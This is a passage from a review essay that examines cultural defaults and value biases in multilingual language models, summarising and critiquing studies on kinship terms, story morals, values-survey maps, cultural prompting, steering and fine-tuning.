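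This result doesn't prove that the shared space is responsible. Japanese web pages translated from English may contain the same awkward sentences, and Nakai and colleagues did not distinguish this explanation from interference inside the model. Larger models did hardly any better, but models with more training on a particular language did better in it than in other non-English languages. So the mix of training languages matters, whether it supplies bad examples or biases the shared space towards English.

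The shared space does not seem to erase distinctions between languages, since later layers still represent colours differently from one language to another. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) followed colour descriptions through each layer of six models. For each language they measured how similar every pair of colours was, then compared these patterns between languages on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Scores ranged from about 0.7 to 0.15, and were highest in the early layers and lowest towards the output.

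This need not conflict with Anthropic's finding that Claude's features overlap most in the middle layers, because the two studies measure different things. A model can arrange colours alike in two languages without using the same features for both, as the models trained on two copies of English did. The late divergence means that colours don't end up in one common arrangement. Loyola and colleagues did not test whether the differences match how speakers divide colours, so the late layers might contain the Russian split between blues or only traces of Russian spelling and grammar.

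The cause of the kinship results is still unknown. Pardasani and Singh do not name one because they could not examine the models' training text. The harder multiple-choice test they propose for future work would help. If GPT-OSS could not choose correctly between *dadiji* and *naniji* for a mother's mother, it would probably have merged the two kinds of grandmother. If it chose correctly, it would have kept the distinction and lost it only when writing the message.

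## Which assumptions and values models express by default

Most requests do not name a culture. When someone asks for a picture of a tree or advice about a job, the model has to fill in many details the request leaves out, and what it fills in is its default. Defaults matter even for a model that has learned cultural distinctions such as the one between *dadiji* and *naniji*, because a user who doesn't notice an assumption has no reason to correct it.

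### Trees and humans

GPT-4o drew trees with roots for Haghighi and colleagues only when the prompt began with "everything in the world is connected". Neither mentioning Iran nor writing the prompt in Persian produced roots. The prompt that did nearly stated the ontology outright, so a user would need to have that ontology in mind already. Four pictures are too few to show how often this happens, and they don't establish that most Iranians would draw the roots.

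The team also asked four chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard) 14 questions, once each. When asked what a human is, GPT-4 and Bard offered several definitions, including biological and cultural ones, but all of them started from a separate biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only after being told to consider non-Western ontologies. When the chatbots listed worldviews, they rarely labelled Western schools of thought as Western but grouped others under headings such as "Indigenous ontologies" and "African ontologies".

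GPT-4 and Bard could both mention Asase Yaa, the Akan Mother Earth, so their training text must have included something about Akan cosmology. No chatbot used such ideas unless someone asked. Haghighi and colleagues suggest that these ideas don't appear unprompted partly because training text has many examples of Western ideas applied in policy and daily life, while much of its material on other ontologies describes them from outside. This is plausible, but the exercise didn't compare the chatbots with people, and an Akan speaker asked the same question in English might also begin with biology.

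Developers can add further defaults when they build on a model. Haghighi and colleagues examined Generative Agents, a simulated world in which a language model controls 25 characters. The model scores each character's memories for importance, and in the developers' example, breakfast scores low and a breakup scores high. Only waking events enter the memory, so a dream can never count as important, although many cultural traditions consider dreams important.

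### The moral of a story

In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) tested whether the morals models draw from stories vary as much as people's. For example, when a hardworking ant refuses to share its food with a grasshopper in Aesop's fable, one reader may conclude that hard work pays off, and another that those who have plenty should share. Wu and Piper took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people per language wrote a one-sentence moral for each story, for a total of 588. Wu and Piper gave the models the same texts and instructed them to answer as a native speaker who grew up in the country concerned.

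The researchers turned each moral into a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

| Who wrote the morals | Similarity to a person's moral in the same language | Similarity to their own morals in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.68 |

For people, both columns compare morals by different individuals. GPT-4o's morals for one story used the word "justice" in 12 of the 14 languages.

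The middle column looks like good news, since both models were closer to individual people than people were to one another. But an average would have the same property. Suppose each person's moral is a point $x_i=m+d_i$, where $m$ is the average and the deviations $d_i$ are independent, with average squared length $\sigma^2$. Then

$$E\,|x_i-x_j|^2=2\sigma^2,\qquad E\,|x_i-m|^2=\sigma^2$$

A model that always answered $m$ would be closer to each person than two people usually are to each other, and its answers would not vary. Wu and Piper likewise suggest that the larger models approximate the centre of the human answers.

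It is less clear that the models have lost differences between cultures. Morals that people wrote in the same language were only about 0.01 more similar than morals written in different languages, so nearly all the human variation in this data is between individuals. The human morals also came from hundreds of people, while each model's came from one system. One person fluent in 14 languages might repeat themselves too. A better test would collect several answers from a model in each language and check whether they are more alike within a language than between languages. The study does show that when everyone consults the same model, something close to the average reading replaces a wide range of readings.

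In a survey with more than 2,100 choices between pairs of morals, people preferred GPT-4o's morals to human-written ones in every condition, although they slightly favoured morals from their own culture. Preference training on choices like these would further reward the average reading.

The models' morals also expressed a recognisable value more often than people's did. For a Korean novel, one Dutch reader wrote "Fate always finds you", while Gemini's German answer was that one must make sacrifices for others. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o label each moral with Schwartz's ten basic values, and it found none of them in 35.9% of the human morals but only 2.6% of the models'. When Gemini did the labelling, the figures were 4.8% and 0.1%, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the labeller, though both found it in the same direction. The models favoured common values such as security and benevolence,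 and expressed power, achievement and hedonism less often than people did.

### Proverbs and metaphors

Writing a whole story gives a model more room to vary than writing a one-line moral. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had four open models write about 13,000 short stories from 414 proverbs in 15 languages. Each model received a proverb in its original language and then in translation. For the Arabic proverb about dogs that bark while the caravan moves on, one story followed a man named Ahmed and his caravan through the desert. When the prompt used the German version, the story also taught perseverance, but with a romance writer who ignores distractions in place of Ahmed and his caravan.

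In 96% of 500 highly similar pairs of stories, the characters who drive the action changed. The researchers ranked the pairs partly by how much the roles had changed, so that figure doesn't describe a typical pair. A model that writes two stories from the same prompt will probably also invent different characters, so language can't account for all of the change.

Different models also wrote similar stories, with similarity scores between 0.78 and 0.88. Alshaalan and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share an abstract understanding of each proverb. But stories about the same proverb should resemble one another anyway, and without stories written by people for comparison, it is hard to tell whether 0.88 is unusually high.

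Metaphors show the default more directly. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like…" with a culturally grounded metaphor. Each prompt named the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no country. The researchers collected 20 answers, all in English, for each combination of sentence and country option. They then tested whether the answers to prompts naming no country were closer to the American answers than to those for each other country.

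The default was closer to the American metaphors in six of the 20 comparisons and closer to another country's in two. The other 12 were inconclusive. The default was closer to the American metaphors than to the Chinese, Indian or Brazilian ones for death, and than to the Indian or Brazilian ones for time. For family there was no significant difference, and for success the default was closer to the Japanese metaphors than to the American ones. Asking only in English may have tilted the default towards America, so this is moderate evidence of an American default for some concepts and no evidence of one for others.

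Naming a country sometimes narrowed the range of answers. Of the 20 metaphors for death in India, 17 used the same image from Hindu philosophy, a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside it into the sky. The image is authentic, but Indian writers also describe death in other ways.

### The language of the question

Users seldom mention their country, but the language they write in can still affect which culture a model's answers reflect. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, with no cultural details. They gave these requests to five small and medium-sized open models in English, Chinese, Hindi, Hebrew, Swahili and Brazilian Portuguese. They then translated the answers into English and asked another model which of six cultures each answer reflected. That model usually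 picked the culture associated with the language of the question.

The judge had to choose one of the six cultures, so even a little local detail could have determined its choice. The answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were also worse than those in English. Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English to check whether the judge was biased against Hindi. The answers originally written in English still scored higher.

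A model can also retrieve more knowledge about a community when asked in that community's language. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, asked eight models everyday questions about several countries, such as the age at which children start preschool. On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China in Chinese than in English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia in Indonesian. Persian gave no advantage on questions about Iran. Yet most of the models still scored higher on questions about the United States. In Spanish, for example, Llama 3 8B scored 74.5 on American life and 58.9 on life in Spain.

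The language of a prompt can affect a model's judgments as well as its factual answers. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, models prompted in English rated the same case of depression as more severe than they did in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Earlier research had found the same pattern in people.

These results seem to conflict with the story morals, which hardly changed between languages. Both could be true if language changes the details a model includes more than the general lesson it draws, as in the stories about perseverance. This is only a guess, because the studies used different models and tasks. If it's right, a user could get advice full of familiar local details that still rests on someone else's idea of what matters.

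### Placing a model on a map of values

Most research on the values models express compares the models' answers with people's answers to surveys. Researchers usually use the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about politics, religion and social life since the 1980s. They often combine it with the European Values Study in a dataset called the Integrated Values Surveys.

The Inglehart–Welzel map uses ten measures from these surveys to place countries with similar values near one another. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the map's horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values and its vertical axis from traditional to secular values. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) links self-expression with tolerance, autonomy and political participation, and links survival with economic security, conformity and distrust.

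Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, describe how to add a model to the map:

1. Take people's answers on happiness, trust, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, political priorities and the qualities they want in children.
2. Find the two weighted combinations of these answers that capture most of the variation. They become the two axes.
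3. Ask the model the same questions and tell it to reply only with a number or a choice from the list. Repeat with small changes in wording, such as "average human being" and "typical person".
4. Apply the same weights to the model's answers and average the resulting positions.

If $a_j$ is the model's answer to item $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the human mean and standard deviation, its position $(X,Y)$ is

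$$z_j=\frac{a_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},\qquad X=1.81\sum_j w_{1j}z_j+0.38,\qquad Y=1.61\sum_j w_{2j}z_j-0.01$$

where $w_{1j}$ and $w_{2j}$ are the weights for the two axes. Answers that match the human mean on every item give $z_j=0$ throughout and a position of $(0.38,-0.01)$.

The standard reference for models is *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), by Yan Tao and colleagues. They placed five GPT models on a map of cultural values in 107 countries, and all five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They attributed this to the training data. They also found that cultural prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a person from a named country, could move the answers closer to that country's.

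In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the test on 12 models, using the 88 countries with complete data. The prompts told each model that it was a human being but named no country. The table gives six of the positions.

| Model | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
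| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Yi 6B | 3.28 | 0.53 |

Every model with a position fell in the self-expression half of the map, including the Chinese models Qwen and Yi. Two models had no position because they refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, would not rate homosexuality or abortion.

Eren and colleagues told five open models to answer as people in 234 occupations, without naming a country. The answers still mostly leaned Western, though they were more secular when the models answered as auditors and risk analysts, and more self-expressive when they answered as dancers and librarians.

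### Noise in the answers

A model's position on the map can depend on how the researcher asks the questions. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated them with neutral, friendly and combative introductions. The change of tone moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.41 units, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the table. It moved Qwen2.5 3B by only 0.11. Across the introductions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about homosexuality had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

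To find out how often such noise matters, they calculated a ratio for each model $m$ and question $q$:

$$\mathrm{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the spread of answers when the same prompt runs ten times, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the spread across 30 introductions, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the spread between the models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, and for six of GPT-4o's ten answers.

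The threshold is strict because it adds the sources of noise together, although independent sources partly cancel. With spreads of 0.3 and 0.4 in the numerator and 0.6 in the denominator, the ratio is 1.17. Combining the first two as independent errors gives $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$ and a ratio of only 0.83. The denominator measures differences between models, not between countries, so if all 12 models gave nearly the same Western answer, the ratio would be very large even though their shared position was clear. The noise therefore undermines claims that one model is more Swedish than another, but not the finding that the models lean the same way.

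Nguyen and Ahmad changed the introductions but kept the questions fixed, so their figures don't measure any effect of option order. In the question about happiness, 1 means "very happy", so a model biased towards the first option would look happy. Reversing the scale would reveal the bias.

The option a model picks from a list may also fail to predict what it writes freely. In the kinship tests, GPT-OSS chose the right word far more often than it wrote it in a message. Nguyen and Ahmad cite a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues, who tested five leading models on cultural surveys and found that the answers were unstable and a poor basis for extrapolation.

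Some of the questions are poorly suited to a model. *Measuring the Machine* points out that certain survey items are about people's experience more than their values. For example, a model told to act as a typical person can only estimate how happy such people say they are. The map also assumes that a model's answers correlate with one another as people's do, which is what allows two numbers to summarise ten answers. Eren and colleagues cite work by Rozen and colleagues in which models given a generic prompt showed only weak consistency of this kind.

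### Models compared with individual people

A map of country averages always has some country nearest to the model, even if none is close. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead compares 106 models with about 95,000 individual respondents to the World Values Survey, converting all the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. Each model answered 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios that varied economic pressure, social norms, risk and hierarchy, so the results cover a range of situations, not just questions asked without context.

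Most leading models clustered tightly at or beyond the edge of the human range. The average distance between people was 0.527. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.608 from the global human average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.643, GPT-5 was 0.974 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Many models were closest to a human type that scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction and accounts for only 10.5% of respondents.

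A model can therefore land near the Protestant European countries on the earlier maps without having the values of people who live there, because it may be more extreme or more uniform than they are. Both methods do place Claude Sonnet 4.6 closer to the human average than GPT-4o is. The plots that show models isolated from human values may exaggerate the gaps, because they reduce ten dimensions to two. The distances don't have that problem, but they depend on how the researchers matched survey questions to Schwartz's values.

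### Cultural consensus analysis

An average answer of 5 on a ten-point scale could mean that everyone chose 5 or that half chose 1 and half chose 9. Cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology, estimates a group's shared answer and how strongly its members share it. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied it to 10 countries and 12 topics in the World Values Survey.

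The method correlates every respondent's answers with every other respondent's and looks for a single pattern behind the correlations. People whose answers follow that pattern closely count for more in the estimate of the shared answers. The strength of the consensus is the share of variation that the pattern explains,

$$VE=\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_r\lambda_r}$$

where the $\lambda_r$ are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations and $\lambda_1$ is the largest. If each pair among $N$ respondents had the same positive correlation $\rho$, this would equal $(1+(N-1)\rho)/N$, which is close to $\rho$ in a large group. So $VE$ is roughly the average agreement between two respondents.

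Pothugunta and Lalor did the same with answers from ten models, giving each model six prompts that named the country. The results therefore show how models portray particular countries, not which values they express by default. In the table, "match" is the proportion of questions on which the models' shared answer equals the people's. "Extra agreement" is the models' $VE$ minus the people's. The first pair of columns covers five countries with little ethnic diversity, such as Japan, and the second pair covers five with greater diversity, such as Malaysia.

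| Topic | Match, less diverse | Extra agreement, less diverse | Match, more diverse | Extra agreement, more diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 0.80 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Corruption | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.36 | −0.31 | 0.44 | −0.03 |

On religion, the models matched people's shared answers but overstated how much people agree. On science and technology, the models agreed with one another on answers that people mostly do not share. On happiness in the less diverse countries, they missed a consensus among people. A test that compared only averages would count religion as a success and might not distinguish the other two failures.

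Some of the extra agreement probably comes from the study's design. The 60 sets of answers came from only ten models, and six sets from one model are likely to be more alike than sets from six people. This can't explain the result for happiness, where the models agreed less than people did.

### Matching answers without matching concepts

Even a model that reproduced the distribution of a country's survey answers might use different concepts from the respondents. Suppose 80% of Akan speakers agree that a person should always help family, and a model agrees in 80% of its answers. If the model uses "family" to mean only parents and children, it could still tell a user that his sister's son has no special claim on him. The survey would miss this error because it has no question about who counts as family.

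A gap on the values map is just as ambiguous, because the model and the community may use a word differently, as people in Vancouver and Beijing do with "immoral". Researchers would have to find out what people and models count as family or immoral before comparing their values.

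## How far prompts, fine-tuning and regional models shift a model toward a community

A model that leans towards Western answers by default may still have learned how people elsewhere would answer. Researchers can test this by trying to change its answers. If a short prompt brings out a community's view, the model had already learned it. If the view appears only after training on new data, the model probably lacked it, but this is weaker evidence because a differently worded prompt might have worked.

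### Naming a country

Tao and colleagues had some success with cultural prompting. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of cultural prompt. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic for Egypt and English for Kenya. One prompt used the local language without naming a country. The others named the country: they added "I am from Egypt", told the model to answer as if it were from Egypt, or asked how someone from Egypt would answer.

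They scored each answer by its distance from the answers people gave. For a question with $K$ options in order, this is

$$d=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|F_H(k)-F_M(k)\right|$$

where $F_H(k)$ is the share of people who chose option $k$ or a lower one, and $F_M(k)$ is the same for the model. The distance is 0 for a perfect match, and 1 if everyone chose one end of the scale and the model chose the other. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the average distance, compared with asking the plain question in English.

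| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "I am from…" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as if you are from…" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "How would someone from… answer?" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking GPT-5.4 to predict another person's answer reduced its distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Telling it the user's country had almost no effect. So GPT-5.4 had learned something about how people in these countries answer, but made little use of it when a user only mentioned their country. That may be reasonable, since the user had not asked how people there typically answer.

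Some of the remaining 0.270 arises because people's answers vary, while the study's totals work out to one model answer per question in each setting. If half of a country chose each end of a scale, any single answer would score 0.5, even from a model that could predict the split exactly.

The prompts helped most with religion and least with trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust than people in India reported, and failed to predict the high trust in China. Qwen's predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States were slightly worse than its default answers. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, familiar contrasts between countries better than small differences between similar ones. A model could learn the large contrasts from what outsiders write about a country. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) also reports that none of the eight models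 given cultural prompts, including two Chinese models, matched China closely.

### Steering hidden states

Studies of this kind record only models' answers. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked inside models to test whether poor answers about a culture come from missing knowledge or from knowledge that prompts fail to bring out. They collected 4,334 statements about life in 22 countries, about half of them written by GPT-4.1, and ran them through versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. With the country names removed, a simple classifier could often identify the country a statement described from Gemma 2's hidden states. It scored 53.2 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure, where guessing would score 4.5.

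The researchers then picked out the features that carried the most information about the country. Mediterranean countries, for example, shared features for olives and olive oil. To steer the model towards one country, they made a steering vector from the difference between that country's average feature activity and the average for the other countries.

Two other models compared the steered answers with answers to prompts that said "I am from…". For the larger Gemma 2, the steered answers won 48% of comparisons on how well they reflected the culture and lost 24%. They won 53% and lost 17% on how rare their cultural details were. Steering also improved answers when the prompt already named the country.

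Steering involves no new training, so the models must already have learned these details. This is the clearest evidence that some cultural failures happen because a model does not use knowledge it has. But the study included only countries with at least 500 statements in the source data, and Egypt was the only African one. Models probably have larger gaps in their knowledge of communities that people write less about.

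Details such as food and festivals are also weak evidence of a model's categories. A vector can make a story mention the right festival without making the model distinguish a mother's brother from a father's brother.

### The language of the prompt and the reasoning

Changing only the language of the question had little effect in the comparison by Wedgwood and colleagues, and other studies find inconsistent effects. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports almost identical average scores for cultural sensitivity in English and local languages, at about 47.5%. Prompts in the local language worked slightly better for Spain, France and Germany. English prompts worked slightly better for Turkey, Korea, India and Japan, possibly because much of the commentary on non-European societies is in English.

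*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that stating the user's country moved the answers of all three models it tested towards collectivist values. Prompting in the user's native language as well moved Claude further in that direction but moved Gemini back. Developers therefore can't assume that prompting a model in a community's language will bring it closer to that community's values.

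The language a model reasons in before answering has a clearer effect, at least on how varied its answers are. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, controlled this language by starting the model's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking" in one of 15 languages. The final answers were always in English. They collected 15 answers to each open-ended question and counted how many were meaningfully different. For Qwen3 8B, 28.6% were different when it reasoned in English, compared with an average of 36.0% in the other languages and 43.7% when it reasoned in a different language for each answer.

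They also averaged the model's hidden states over its reasoning in each language. The averages for different languages fell in separate regions, and the model's answers were more varied in languages whose averages were further from English, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88 across four models. This is evidence that the hidden states differ, but not necessarily the concepts, because Hebrew and English text would produce somewhat different hidden states even if they expressed the same ideas.

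Xu and Zhang also tested questions from the World Values Survey, measuring how evenly a model's answers were spread over the options. Mixing the languages of reasoning raised Qwen3 8B's score from 40.0 to 59.0 out of 100. For Qwen3 32B, asking for novel answers scored higher than mixing in their results (53.4 compared with 50.4), although they describe mixing as consistently the best method.

A wider spread of answers can also take a model further from a particular community. If 90% of a community agree on a yes-or-no question, a model that gives answers in the same proportion scores 47 on this measure, while a model that splits its answers evenly scores 100.

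### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so it could supply a view that the model lacks. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) fine-tuned two small models, Bielik from Poland and Qwen3 4B from China. They described 63 kinds of people by country, sex, age and education, and had the models answer as each of them how important God is in their life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The countries were China, the United States and Slovakia, which stood in for Poland because the survey had no recent Polish data.

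Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 did worst on the Chinese groups. Just over half of the Chinese respondents chose 1, while Qwen3 usually answered 7 or 8.

Czolgowski and Iyasele then picked the five groups that each model matched worst and trained it on those groups' most common answers to survey questions on topics other than religion. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. Bielik's five groups were all American, and its distance from their answers about God fell by 16.8% on average. The researchers take this as a sign that Bielik had learned how these Americans answer in general.

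The effects on other groups suggest that Bielik simply raised its rating of the importance of God for everyone, and may have learned nothing specific about Americans. Its average distance from the Slovak groups fell by 10.4%, but its distance from the Chinese groups rose by 50.2%. Americans and Slovaks rate the importance of God fairly high and Chinese respondents rate it low, so a higher rating for everyone would bring Bielik closer to the American and Slovak groups and move it further from the Chinese ones. Czolgowski and Iyasele also describe the change as a global shift.

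The five groups used for Qwen3 were all Chinese, and fine-tuning made the model's answers worse for four of them. The study tested only one question and did not examine hidden states.

### Matching the majority and losing the differences

Training a model on many countries at once can make its answers for all of them alike, though it should avoid favouring one country. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on survey answers from 14 countries. They measured alignment by how closely a model's answers matched those of individual respondents, and diversity by how much its answers differed between people from different countries.

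| Measure | People | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 3.9 to 10.0 |
| Answers that match the most common human choice | 50.0% | 38.5% to 41.6% | 47.6% to 57.7% |
| Average number of options used | 3.61 | 2.06 to 2.66 | 1.06 to 1.65 |

Alignment rose for all six models, by up to 11.9 points, but they achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Leaving out the American and Australian training data did not prevent this uniformity, so the cause was not simply too many Western respondents.

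Part of the trade-off comes from scoring models on individual matches. Suppose 60% of a group say yes and 40% say no, and nothing in the prompt indicates who says which. A model that always answers yes matches 60% of them. One that answers yes 60% of the time reproduces the group's diversity, but matches only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$. Similarly, a chatbot trained on a mixture of communities loses the diversity of their answers when it always gives the most probable one.

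The scoring doesn't explain all of the models' answers, though. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "do not trust very much". Zhang and colleagues suggest that this answer is safe because it is close to most people's, but by their own measure "trust somewhat" would be closer, because more than half of respondents chose it.

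Fine-tuning also changed which neurons were most active. Zhang and colleagues recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question. In most cases, fewer than 10% of them were still in the top 100 after fine-tuning. They argue that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a smaller part of the model, but they do not claim to have proved that this causes the loss of diversity. Fine-tuning on unrelated text might also change which neurons are most active, so the result does not show that the models' concepts changed.

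### Regional and multilingual models

Some developers build a model for one language or region from the start. Wedgwood and colleagues tested three such models with the same survey questions: Jais-2 for Arabic, YandexGPT-5-Lite for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. When the models predicted how someone from the country would answer, Airavata improved by 0.031, about as much as Claude but much less than GPT-5.4 (0.093). Jais-2 got slightly worse in Arabic, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini improved by more than 0.11. YandexGPT did slightly better than GPT-5.4 at answering as if it were from Russia, but not at predicting a Russian's answer.

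This comparison may be unfair to the regional models. It measures improvement over each model's own answers in English, so a model that began closer to its community would have less room to improve. Jais-2 and YandexGPT are also small, with 8 billion parameters each.

Regional training seems to help models use local knowledge in the local language. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) reports that for most languages, models did better on culture-specific questions when these were translated into English. Models in general did not do better when asked in Arabic, but models built in the United Arab Emirates did.

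Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the Swiss model Apertus with OLMo 2, an open model trained mostly on English, and the result depended heavily on the test. INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages, while CulturalBench and BLEnD test knowledge of different cultures.

| Model | INCLUDE | CulturalBench | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 54.8 | 55.2 | 72.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.8 | 69.5 | 73.2 |
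| Apertus 70B | 57.0 | 58.1 | 75.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 50.6 | 74.8 | 79.4 |

Multilingual training clearly helped Apertus answer questions in many languages, but the English-trained models did as well or better on the other two tests. Apertus has since improved, and Xu and colleagues report that the smaller version of Apertus 1.5 leads fully open models of its size on cultural benchmarks.

These tests all measure factual knowledge, and a model can know many facts about a community without using its categories. The test of whether models give English meanings to other languages' words comes closer to measuring concepts. Apertus 70B's low error rate on that test suggests that its training preserved some distinctions that other models lose, although this evidence also comes only from the models' answers.

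*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best overall score but was not the best model for 36 of 91 languages. A model that scores well in a language can also do better on questions about some of the communities that speak it than others. Asking in Spanish rather than English helped more with questions about some Spanish-speaking countries than others.

### Data from the communities themselves

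In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of Sri Lankan values from an online survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English. They kept the 40 values that more than half of the 205 respondents endorsed. They then used GPT-5-Mini to turn local news stories into about 150,000 short situations, each with an explanation of how it supports one of the values, and Google Translate to produce the Sinhala versions. A model therefore wrote most of the fine-tuning data, although the community chose the values.

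The researchers fine-tuned three models on this data mixed with 50,000 general Sinhala examples. They then tested the models on 1,000 questions about which of two statements was justifiable. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and method | English | Sinhala |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, all parameters | 72.9% → 92.5% | 49.1% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, LoRA | 72.9% → 73.9% | 49.1% → 84.1% |
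| Qwen3.5 9B, LoRA | 72.6% → 73.6% | 56.3% → 73.5% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, LoRA | 81.3% → 73.0% | 65.5% → 40.8% |

In both Qwen runs with LoRA, nearly all the gain was in Sinhala. We would expect English answers to improve too if the data had taught the models Sri Lankan values, so they may mainly have become better at Sinhala or at answering in the required format. Before fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen gave unusable answers 18% of the time. Training all of its parameters improved both languages, which is better evidence that it learned something about the values. Larger models may not have needed the data, since Gemma 4 31B scored 95.3% without it.

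The training data contains no Tamil, although Tamil speakers took part in the survey, and the 50% threshold removes values held strongly by a minority. The data also contains no cases where two values conflict, because every explanation presents the situation as supporting a value.

For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected more detailed data from over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants answered questions about concrete situations and ranked the values behind their answers, once for their own views and once for what they believed their community expects.

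The team compared these answers with those of general, regional and culturally fine-tuned models. Cultural prompts brought the models' answers closer to each community's, but the answers of random subsets of its members were closer still. The models' answers also varied less than people's. They were closer to the views of adults under 45 than to those of older people. They were also closer to what participants thought their community expects than to what participants themselves believed.

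Collecting preferences from more communities may help less than developers hope. Yao and colleagues studied users' explanations of why they preferred one chatbot answer to another in existing conversations about values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. The share mentioning agreement with values was about the same even when the two answers expressed very different values. Preference training on such choices would mostly reward helpful answers, whoever supplied the ratings.

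Asking people for their values directly avoids this problem, but models influenced this dataset too. Before participants saw the questions, the researchers removed those on which models gave similar answers for different cultures. Participants therefore probably saw no questions about disagreements between people that no model reflects. They could still raise these disagreements in the general principles they wrote about family, work and other subjects.

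## Whether a majority ontology misrepresents the communities a model serves

Survey answers alone can't show whether a majority's ontology misrepresents other communities. The charge needs an argument along these lines:

1. What the members of a community value depends partly on the categories they use.
2. A model interprets their requests through its own categories.
3. The two sets of categories differ in places that matter to the community.
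4. Neither the model nor the user corrects for the difference.
5. So the model acts on a distorted version of what these people value.

The argument starts by applying the pointers problem to a community instead of a single person. Rane and colleagues similarly argue that developers must align a model's concepts with people's before they can align its values. The fifth claim is hard to reject for anyone who accepts the first four, so the dispute is about how often all four are true at the same time.

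### Knowing how to ski

Mizumoto and colleagues describe a student who has never skied but spends several days reading a beginners' book from cover to cover and watching skiing videos. They report that 68% of Japanese speakers said he knows how to ski, compared with 19% of English speakers.

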